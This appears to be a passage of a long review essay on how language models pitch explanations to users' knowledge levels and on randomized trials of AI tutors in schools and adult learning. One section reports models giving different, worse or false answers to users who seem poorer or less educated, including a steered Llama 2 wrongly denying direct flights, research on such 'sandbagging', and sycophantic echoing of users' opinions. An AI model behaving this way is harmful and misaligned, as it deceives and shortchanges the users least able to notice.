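Stating a level is the most direct method and the easiest to test. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to answer 400 "why" questions, each for people with an elementary-school, a high-school and a graduate education. Human raters, acting as educators, judged which group each explanation suited without knowing which one the researchers had requested. The majority verdict matched the request only 50% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. The raters judged most of the explanations to be high-school level, and even judged a few of those meant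 for elementary school to be graduate level.

Explanations found on the web matched their intended level 79% of the time, on a much smaller set of 40 questions. The paper attributes these explanations to lay people, but the researchers chose them, taking elementary ones from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, high-school ones from blogs and similar pages, and graduate ones from journals and research papers. Because these sources already cater to different audiences, the 79% is a fair benchmark for what a careful searcher can find, but it does not show how well ordinary people adjust their own explanations.

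GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 4.6 sentences for elementary school to 8.5 for graduates, and used more complex words. But the readability scores for the three levels overlapped a good deal, and three smaller open models showed the same pattern. In a second study, people judged explanations by whether they offered new information and connected with what they already knew. On average, they found GPT-4's explanations 20% less suited to their needs than those from the web.

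That version of GPT-4 is now very old. Panigrahi and August tested more recent models on 98 scientific questions, each with an expert-written answer. A model had to turn that answer into five versions in a single reply, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. In another run, the audiences ranged from a child to an expert. The table gives the share of questions for which jargon increased at all four steps from the simplest version to the most advanced.

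| Model | College student to senior researcher | Child to expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning | 46% | 80% |

These figures are better than they look. Five random values would be in ascending order only once in 120 tries on average, so even 18% is far above chance. Panigrahi and August describe GPT-5.1's 51% on the number of facts, in the child-to-expert run, as close to chance, but that would be true only of a single step, not of four in a row. It is also hard to say how an explanation for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior PhD student. On the first and widest step, from college student to junior PhD student, jargon rose for 88% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model.

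So recent models distinguish reliably between broad levels but not between fine ones, at least in their vocabulary. A beginner mostly needs the broad distinction. However, the study measured only the texts and didn't test whether children could follow the versions written for them.

A label such as "high school" also covers people who think in different ways. Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Code Explanations Adapt to Diverse Problem-Solvers' Needs?*, prompted six open models to explain code to people with different problem-solving styles. They identified 13 ways the models changed their language, but this does not show that the changes helped anyone.

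### When the model has to guess

Many users never mention their level. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) examined 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They used GPT-4 Turbo to rate both the user and Copilot on a five-point scale from novice to expert. GPT-4 Turbo rated 64% of users as novices in the subject they were asking about, and 77% of Copilot's contributions at the top two levels.

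A good teacher of beginners may also come across as an expert, so the gap is not a fault in itself. In a more revealing test, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo guess the user's level again, from Copilot's replies alone. This guess was higher than the rating based on the user's own messages in 57% of the conversations, and lower in only 4%. More often than not, Copilot seems to have written for someone more knowledgeable than the user.

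This fits the results for GPT-4, even though one study suggests that its answers drift towards a middle level and the other that they drift upwards. If most users are novices, an answer written for someone with moderate knowledge is already too advanced for them.

Users did not seem to mind the mismatch. Estimated satisfaction was higher when Copilot's replies were expert, whatever the user's level, although users tended to write more when the two levels matched. Novices may like an impressive answer even if they only partly understand it. Because a language model estimated the satisfaction and all these results are correlations, they cannot show whether a better match would have pleased users more or less.

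Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tried to improve the guess by adding typing data. They recorded how long 40 students held down each key, how long they paused between keys and how often they hit backspace while asking a chatbot about chemistry, computer science and business. For each of 1,270 questions, the student rated their own knowledge of the topic on the same five-point scale. GPT-4.1 then predicted the rating from the question's wording and the typing data. Its predictions were off by 0.398 of a level on average, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method.

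One student who rated themselves an expert asked for everything the model knew about two methods of scheduling tasks on a computer. GPT-4.1 labelled the student a novice who wanted an overview when it had only the wording of the request. When it also had typing data, which showed that the student typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it labelled them an expert.

However, typing accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since the error was already down to 0.488 with the wording alone. The large gain probably came from giving GPT-4.1 ten earlier questions from the same student, along with the student's own ratings. Examples from other students worked less well. A user would therefore have to state her level ten times before the system could guess it this well.

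The earlier methods were also easy to beat. Students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would have had an average error of about 0.95, lower than 1.162.

Students' average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when answers took their level into account, but those answers used the level the students had reported, not the one the system inferred. Park and colleagues later tested the inferred level with 16 returning students and a newer model. Satisfaction was 3.59 without any level, 3.98 with the inferred level and 4.01 with the reported one, so the inferred level pleased students about as much as the reported one. Neither experiment shows that the students learned more from the answers they preferred.

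Some of the students also changed their self-ratings during a session, rating themselves higher as a topic became familiar and lower when they ran into a new concept. A memory profile that lists someone as a beginner in chemistry could therefore be out of date by the end of a single conversation.

### When the first answer misses

A bad first guess at the user's level does little harm if the conversation corrects it. Panigrahi and August watched 16 people, mostly academics, explore unfamiliar scientific topics. Each person used an ordinary chatbot and a version with a slider that changed the complexity of a reply. Thirteen found that the ordinary chatbot's level varied, sometimes with too much detail or jargon and sometimes with too little, and seven of the 16 ended up stating the level they wanted in a follow-up message. Thirteen liked adjusting the level with the slider, although ten wanted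 its five settings to differ more.

These people asked for what they wanted, but a good tutor checks what a learner understands and adapts without being asked. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether instructions could make a model do this. They had 277 people spend up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1 70B. For some participants, they instructed the model only to explain the topic. For the others, they also instructed it to find out what the person did not understand and to adapt.

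With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions about what people already knew, and people sent an average of 9.3 messages, compared with 8.2 with the plain version. They also explained more in their own words and rated the model higher for its teaching behaviour. But they did no better on the comprehension test afterwards, getting 74.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.1% for people who had the plain version. More people in the group with the longer instructions did very well and more did badly, which may mean the approach suited some and not others.

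The model was better at asking questions than at using the answers. In 14 of the conversations, a participant signalled confusion and the researchers could compare the explanations before and after. They used the Gunning Fog index, another readability formula, in which higher scores mean harder text. After the signal, the score fell by 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. This is a very small sample, and a higher score does not always mean a worse answer, since a well-chosen example can clear up confusion even if its sentences are long. Still, the model does not seem to have simplified reliably when someone was confused.

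Fichtel and colleagues also note that people often had to make an extra effort to show the model what they had not understood. The beginner did this by writing that she was lost. Another person might have been too embarrassed to say so, or might have thought she understood when she didn't.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Simplifying always means leaving something out. "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight and lets most of the red through" omits violet, so the beginner could object, and when she did, the model could supply what was missing. "Blue light is too weak to get through the air" is about as short and as easy to read, but it is false, so she could not safely rely on it when asking follow-up questions.

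Human writers also struggle to be simple and correct at once. A blog post about technical writing, *simple explanations without sounding condescending* (2020), mentions plain-language explanations that are not true in any useful way. Its author sympathises because doing both is so hard. The online text that models train on includes such explanations.

The measures in this section would not detect false explanations. Panigrahi and August's count of facts shows how much a simpler version leaves out, but not whether the rest is true. ELI-WHY's raters judged whether an explanation suited its audience, which a false explanation can also do.

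The blog post also recommends keeping some jargon so that readers have something to search for. Removing every technical term may make a reply easier to read, but it also makes the reply harder to check. If the model mentions "Rayleigh scattering" once, the beginner can look it up in an encyclopedia and check what she has been told.

### Different answers for different people

A model that picks up clues about a user's knowledge can also respond to traits that have little to do with it. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told models that they were teaching, for example, a low-income, disabled or female student. In one task, the model chose among existing explanations of a subject at different levels. In another, it wrote its own, and the researchers estimated the grade level of the text with three readability formulas.

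GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B all varied the level according to the student's traits. On average, the differences were largest for income, and the widest gaps between two groups appeared for income and disability. Sex and race made the least difference. The direction of the differences was not consistent. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave female students easier ones than male students, and physically disabled students harder ones than able-bodied students. When it wrote the explanations itself, both patterns reversed.

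The test is artificial, because the model had to choose a level and the trait was its only information about the student. In a real conversation, the student's own words would give it better evidence. The researchers also standardised their scores within each kind of trait, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone how many school grades separate the groups. Even so, income does not measure what someone knows about physics, and a model should not use it that way.

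Newer models have not clearly improved. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) included the choosing task in a wider set of fairness tests, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being fairer. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.25, GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.43 and DeepSeek-V3 0.68. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.87. A high score does not necessarily mean good teaching, since a model that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly even-handed without adjusting to anyone's level.

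Some differences go beyond the level of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues asked their altered Llama 2 about transport to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed its activations towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. One volunteer asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got eight days after changing the socioeconomic status setting. Another noticed that changing the education or status setting made the answer much shorter.

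These anecdotes come from one old model, but they show what to look for. A less educated user should get the same truth in plainer words, not a false claim about flights. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research on "sandbagging", in which models give worse answers to users who seem less educated. Such a user would have trouble noticing because she sees only her own answer. A model can also use similar clues to guess a user's opinions and repeat them back to her, which is a form of sycophancy.

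### Adjusting the problems instead of the explanation

Explanations that fit people better may not teach them more. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found no detectable gain from personalised explanations of students' mistakes over generic ones, but it did find a gain from guiding students to correct the mistakes. What learners work on after an explanation may matter more than how well the explanation fits them.

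Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The students all had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which withheld answers from students who had not made a real effort. A randomly chosen half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem.

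The program kept many possible descriptions of each student, with different values for starting skill, learning speed and the highest level the student could reach. After each problem, it gave more weight to the descriptions that fitted what had happened. Its evidence included a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts the student had needed and how good their conversation with the chatbot was. A student who kept asking for the answer produced different evidence from one who asked what a line of code did. The program then simulated many possible sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted performance and gave the student the first problem in it.

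Students took the final exam on paper, without AI. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adapted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move an average student up about six percentile points. The margin of error is wide, and the gain could be anywhere from roughly 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations. Chung and colleagues write that the gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, which is a lot for a five-month course. Chung told The Hechinger Report, which covered the March 2026 draft, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

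Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). Both halves of the class completed about the same number of problems, but students with adapted problems spent about three minutes longer on each. The researchers think the extra engagement explains the gain, which is plausible, but they did not assign study time at random, so something else could have raised both study time and scores.

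Every student had the chatbot, so the trial shows the value of choosing problems well rather than that of the chatbot itself. The students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and the certificate counted towards college applications. Python exercises also come with automatic tests, which provide much better evidence about a student than a casual conversation about the sky would.

Chung explains that a responsive chatbot isn't enough because "students usually don't know what they don't know," and this applies outside the classroom too. The beginner happened to think of violet light. If she hadn't, nothing would have prompted a model that only answered her questions to mention it, however well its answers matched her level.

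## How conversation with a model can produce learning

Asking why the sky isn't violet helped the beginner learn even before the model answered. She had to remember the explanation of scattering, apply it to a colour nobody had mentioned, and notice that the result didn't match the sky she saw. Someone who reads the same explanation and simply agrees with it has done none of this work.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research suggesting that people often learn more when they retrieve information from memory, explain their reasoning and work through errors than when they look at finished solutions. But struggling helps only if they get enough support to keep them from giving up or repeating the same failed attempt. A language model can provide that support, but it can also give the finished solution to anyone who asks for it.

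### What the learner has to do

Putting an idea into one's own words, which psychologists call self-explanation, means producing the steps instead of recognising them. Suppose the beginner tries to explain back to the model why the sky is blue. She gets as far as "the air scatters the blue" and finds that she can't say why the sky turns red at sunset. She probably wouldn't have noticed that gap by rereading. If the model offers a summary before she tries, she only has to agree with it.

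A model can ask questions without making the learner recall anything. In *How I Would Go About Learning an Arbitrary Subject*, Skycak describes having GPT-4o teach him biology. It explained a point and then asked him a question he could answer by copying from the sentence above. He had to tell it to make him recall the information from memory.

To ask a question, a learner has to notice what she doesn't understand and put it into words. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises, found that students often struggled to do this with its AI tutor, as Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away*. A very complete reply can remove the need for this work, especially if it ends with suggested follow-ups to click on.

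A learner must commit to an answer before she can get feedback on a mistake. The beginner said that the sky reflects the sea, so the model could correct her. If she had only asked why the sky is blue, she might have kept her theory alongside the correct explanation. Quick feedback also reaches her while she still remembers how she arrived at her answer. But if the feedback gives only the right answer, she can adopt it without finding out where her reasoning went wrong.

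A chatbot also lets people practise without embarrassment, but they benefit only if they use that freedom to try answers they are unsure of or ask questions they think are stupid. This advantage is plausible, though none of the trials below isolated it. Privacy also makes it easier to ask for the answer, since there is no teacher to disappoint. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase an exchange in which a pupil who had already got a problem wrong demanded the answer, seeing no point in doing the problem again.

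### Doing well with help and doing well alone

People can do a task better with a model's help and be no better at it afterwards. Any claim that people learn from chatbots therefore depends on whether they could use the chatbot when tested and how long after the lesson the test came.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. They did better with the help than they did without it in the third phase. In that last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of this gap may have existed from the start, because people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to.

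The distinction also matters for interpreting the favourable averages in this field. *The calculator analogy* reports that four 2025 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) linked language model use to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge, but it treats this young literature as provisional. A 2026 Stanford review that Oreopoulos and colleagues cite found that AI often improves students' performance while they have it, but that evidence on what they can do without it is limited and mixed.

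The best-known demonstration is an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

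During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain GPT-4 chat, and a third group had a guarded version of it. The scores below are out of 100 and are adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades. They come from an earlier version of the paper, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
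|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded GPT-4 tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chat did 48% better than those with textbooks during practice, but 17% worse on the exam. The exam loss is real but less dramatic than the percentage sounds, since it amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The developers instructed the plain version to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The most common message from students was "What is the answer?" The developers instructed the guarded version to ask for the student's own work first, give as little help as necessary and never reveal the full solution. They also gave it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

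Because the guarded tutor differed in both respects, the exam results alone don't show which difference protected its users. The plain version gave a correct answer only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that its faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. Scores should have dropped if students had absorbed that reasoning. Its arithmetic mistakes, which students could have caught, lowered their practice scores about as much as its mistakes in logic. Both results suggest that students were copying its answers.

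The guarded tutor prevented most of the harm but produced no gain. Its users scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but about the same on the exam, where they believed they had done significantly better. Students with the plain chat did not realise they had done worse. Learners' sense of how much they have understood is therefore poor evidence of what they have learned, though in casual conversation it is usually the only evidence they have.

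Students took the exam directly after practice, so the experiment measured what they could do alone within the same session and did not test how they would do a month later. Chatbots were also a novelty at the time. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

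### Tutors that follow a lesson plan

Another trial from the same autumn had a much better result. Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues built an AI tutor for an introductory course and published their findings in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an earlier version of the paper. The researchers randomly assigned fewer than 200 undergraduates to learn a topic either in class or from the tutor in their rooms. The following week, the groups swapped for a second topic. The two topics were surface tension and fluid flow.

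Students took short tests before and after each lesson, and they learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor as in the classroom, in less time. The classroom was a demanding comparison because Kestin's students first work on problems together, then get feedback and explanations, rather than just listening to a lecture.

The tutor's success came in structured sessions, where students worked through the same activities as the class rather than asking whatever they liked. The tutor had the correct solutions and the feedback Kestin had planned to give. Its instructions were to write no more than a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a step before seeing the answer. Researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom.

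The guarded tutor in Turkey followed similar rules but produced no gain, possibly because the students had just heard their teacher review the topic and used the AI only for practice. At Harvard, the AI introduced material new to the students. Kestin thinks current models are better at this than at what people usually mean by tutoring, because introducing a topic requires less knowledge of the individual student. If he is right, that is encouraging for a curious beginner. But the Harvard students took their second test immediately after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much of the physics they remembered later.

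*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in British schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online maths platform that divides its material into short units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to chat with an AI tutor. Human teachers checked each of the tutor's messages.

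Each tutoring session then went to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching, again at random. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three points after the help.

| Help after the first mistake | Same question again | At least one correct answer in the rest of the unit | First question of the next unit |
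|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over a written hint was almost 28 percentage points on the question pupils had just discussed, but 10 points on a new topic. The human tutor's advantage fell from about 26 points to under 5. Anyone who looked only at the corrected answers would have greatly overestimated how much pupils could transfer to the next unit.

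The LearnLM trial compared human tutors who had AI drafts with human tutors who did not. The researchers emphasise the 5.5-point advantage with LearnLM on new topics, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the drafts may not have helped. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often to adjust the pace. Explaining an answer can help a pupil learn, but the tutors reported that LearnLM kept asking why an answer was right after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on.

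### When help comes after a mistake

Pupils using LearnLM got help only after answering wrongly. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this idea on a larger scale with NUMI, a maths practice platform they built for the purpose. More than 6,000 pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for one class period in March 2026 and took a short test about a week later.

Half of the pupils, chosen at random, had an AI tutor that took them through a problem step by step after their first mistake. They could also ask it for help getting started, and then had to choose between a sensible first step and a plausible wrong one. The other pupils used the same platform without the tutor and saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake, so the experiment compared guidance with a ready answer after a mistake.

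The researchers also randomly assigned some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on, while others could move on more freely. Among pupils who needed three in a row, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These figures are less reliable than the trial's other results because the AI also affected which pupils made mistakes, so the groups being compared were no longer strictly random.

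On the test a week later, the AI had a possible benefit only among pupils who had needed three correct answers in a row to move on. In this group, 40.2% of pupils with the AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. Those with the AI did no better on the matching question about a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that any gain came from the practice itself. Among pupils who could move on more freely, the AI made almost no difference to the test results.

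Three percentage points is sizeable compared with the effect of practice alone, which had raised scores on the first exercise by only about four. Philip Oreopoulos, who led the study, gave a fair reading of the result when he told FutureEd that there are "some hints that it has some positive value against no AI at all".

The three-in-a-row rule produced another gap between performance and learning. Without the AI, it raised the share of pupils who got three consecutive right answers by almost 29 percentage points, yet those pupils did no better a week later. Some may have guessed until they got lucky, and others may have understood the method briefly and then forgotten it. A beginner has at least as much reason to be cautious about treating a chatbot's agreement three times in a row as evidence of learning.

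### Pupils who left the tutor alone

NUMI intervened when a pupil made a mistake, whereas most AI tutors wait for pupils to ask for help, which many never do. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo was instructed to give hints and ask questions without supplying answers. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The remaining grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

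Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. That would move an average pupil up two or three percentile places. The margin of error for the two years combined just includes zero, although a separate estimate of progress per term is somewhat firmer. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3, but intensive ones often cost thousands of dollars per pupil, while this one cost about $15.

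These gains resemble what the same platform produces without AI. Earlier research on ordinary Khan Academy practice estimated an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that made the best use of their time. The figure in Tennessee was 0.0072, so the practice exercises could account for the whole gain. The trial did not randomly assign pupils to Khan Academy with or without Khanmigo, so it can't rule out a contribution from the tutor.

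Khanmigo's contribution was probably small, because pupils seldom used it. In the second year, 96% of them sent it at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. Of all messages, 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers are partly to be expected when a tutor asks short questions, but these chats contained little self-explanation.

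When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, pupils' behaviour did not detectably change, so having the tutor on screen was apparently not enough to make them talk to it. More of NUMI's pupils, who were in the same district, engaged with its AI, probably because it gave them something specific to do about a mistake they had just made.

Younger children used their tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools, with 174 pupils in one district and 181 in another. Among pupils working independently, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used it, despite having scheduled time for it. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, compared with the 30 the provider recommended. Those who did use it tended to be stronger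 pupils.

A randomly chosen group of pupils had a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. These pupils used the tutor for about one more minute a week in the first district and four more in the second, and read 71% to 80% more stories. Their reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising given how little time they spent on it.

Results can be much better when a timetable ensures that pupils use the tool. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where pupils had two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, and gained about 0.36 standard deviations. These schools differ from the American ones in too many ways to credit the timetable alone. Still, because pupils in the American trials used the tutors so little, those trials are better evidence of whether children seek help from an AI tutor than of what they learn once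 they talk to one.

### Adults who teach themselves

Adults who open a chatbot out of curiosity have already chosen to talk to it, so low use is less of a problem for them. Researchers know much less about what these adults learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several experiments that randomly gave some people access to a model and observed how they used it.

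In one of these, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn a programming library that was new to them. Those with access to AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster at the task. The percentage is the same as in the Turkish school, but the loss was almost four times as large when measured in standard deviations (0.74). Screen recordings showed that engineers who engaged with the material tended to keep learning, while those who handed the work to the AI tended to score lower.

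In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was no longer available.

In a further set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025), 117 people wrote essays, and those with ChatGPT wrote better ones but gained no more knowledge than the others. They also checked their own work and understanding less while writing.

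The experiments' results are mixed on whether access to AI helps, but three of them link better learning to similar habits. Those habits may not cause the learning, because people chose how to use the model, and a conscientious engineer might both ask more questions and remember more. The Turkish trial comes closer to testing cause and effect because it randomly assigned some classes a tutor that withheld answers. Withholding answers, together with including correct solutions in the tutor's instructions, removed most of the harm, but students with this tutor learned no more than those with textbooks.

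Observational research on competitive programmers suggests that habits may matter over a longer period too. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even when one uses AI to replace practice and the other uses it to extend practice. Stronger signs of AI use in users' records were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those with links to teams for two elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI more wisely, or some other difference may have protected them.

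The comparison closest to everyday curiosity is between a chatbot and web search. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people researched a question using either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, while the search-engine users appeared to engage with the subject in more depth. Comparing several pages and deciding which to believe is tiresome, but it may be part of how people learn from a search, and a chatbot that has already combined the pages removes that work.

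The same article cites research in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. As in Turkey, the students' sense of how well they were learning was unreliable.

### Whether an explorer needs a course

Skycak argues that even a motivated adult will rarely learn a subject well by chatting about it. He wanted to learn more biology to have deeper conversations with his wife, a graduate student in the field. He gave GPT-4o a long document on efficient teaching and asked it for rigorous lessons of 20 to 30 minutes.

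In the first session he answered 18 questions and spent about ten minutes correcting the way the model taught. The model began with questions that resembled essay topics, then kept quizzing him on things it had not explained, so he had to stop it and ask what a ribosome was. In the second session it tried to review material it had never tested him on, and he spent most of his time making further corrections. He put all of his corrections into the instructions for the third session, and from then on the lessons worked better than any other biology resource he had found.

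He attributes this to his own expertise in how people learn. When he behaves more like a typical student, he writes, "things go completely off the rails". He concludes that a chatbot can save some time for the few people who could have taught themselves from textbooks. Nearly everyone else, he says, needs a full learning system that chooses the order of topics, sets the problems and schedules the reviews. His example of such a system is Math Academy, an online maths course.

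One man's sessions with GPT-4o, now an old model, cannot show what nearly everyone needs, and a newer model might require fewer corrections. But his main point doesn't depend on which model he used, because beginners are poorly equipped to judge what to study next or when to review it. In the Python course in Taipei, students learned more when a program chose the difficulty of their problems, which supports his point.

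One reply is that exploration has other aims. The woman who asked about the sky will never sit an exam in optics. She may want to satisfy her curiosity, find out whether physics interests her, or learn enough to follow a documentary. By those standards, the conversation can succeed even if she soon forgets the fourth-power law. She might well have given up on a course that made her complete a unit on waves first.

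This reply works for people who know that they are exploring. It excuses forgetting and gaps in coverage, but not false beliefs, since even a casual explorer wants what she picks up to be true. The reply also becomes weaker as her aims change. If she chats about nutrition for a month and then starts advising her friends, Skycak's objection applies in full, because she is relying on knowledge that nobody, including her, has tested.

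### From lessons to open conversation

None of these trials tested adults without the model a month after they had talked to it about whatever interested them, so the beginner can't use the results to predict how much she will learn. The doubling at Harvard and the 17% loss in Turkey both depended on particular tasks, instructions and tests.

People who ask a model questions out of curiosity can also follow an explanation without being able to give one. This happened with teenagers solving equations and with professional engineers, and there is no reason to expect curiosity to prevent it. The beginner can check by closing the chat and explaining to a friend the next day why the sky is blue.

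The advice to ask for explanations and not solutions is harder to apply when the question itself calls for an explanation. A pupil who asks how to solve an equation still has to solve it, but the beginner who asks why the sky is blue has nothing left to do once she has read the answer. She has to create further work for herself, by predicting what should happen to violet light or by trying to explain a sunset before the model does.

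Feedback after a mistake carries over only partly to open conversation. NUMI had the right answer to every problem, LearnLM received a description of the pupil's misconception, and Kestin's tutor worked from his solutions and notes. Nobody prepares such material for an open conversation, so the model has to recognise the mistake from its training, and the user has to state her belief clearly enough to reveal it.

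Curious adults presumably ask more questions than pupils in remedial maths, but they may be reluctant to attempt answers, because asking a question is easier than risking an answer. Even among the Israeli students who volunteered their chat logs, only about a fifth of messages shared the student's own work. NUMI's pupils had to submit an answer before the step-by-step correction began, whereas a person exploring on her own has to choose to make the attempt. The correction then depends on the model being accurate about the subject and contradicting her when she is wrong.

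## Why a model can be wrong and sound certain

Current models can do physics far harder than the beginner's questions about the sky. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations whose answers nobody had published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no human hints but could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than $3.

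The one real miss was a puzzle about finding the equation behind a given curve, with some play on the wording, and no other model solved it either. Several other answers seemed wrong until the researchers went back to the experts who had set those problems. The experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers agreed with the corrected versions. Astra still got 46 right without the web, so its stored numbers must encode a large part of the physics literature. All the problems were well-defined extensions of known results. Each model attempted the set only once, so the scores could shift a little in a second run.

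Other models make many more mistakes. With web access, the three weakest in the comparison solved between 21 and 34 of the problems. *Physics* (2025), a collection of university-level problems, now includes scores for recent models, from 90.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 63.8% for a small open model from Mistral. Astra scored lowest in optics, the beginner's subject, with 41 of 51 correct. Some of the answers marked wrong may be right, since other answer keys could contain errors like those the physicists found in their own.

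The wrong answers could look quite credible. In a problem about four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 found the relevant paper and used its formulas, which hold only in five dimensions. A specialist would probably have noticed the mismatch, but anyone else would have seen formulas from a real paper on the right topic.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that errors like this follow from the way developers train and test models.

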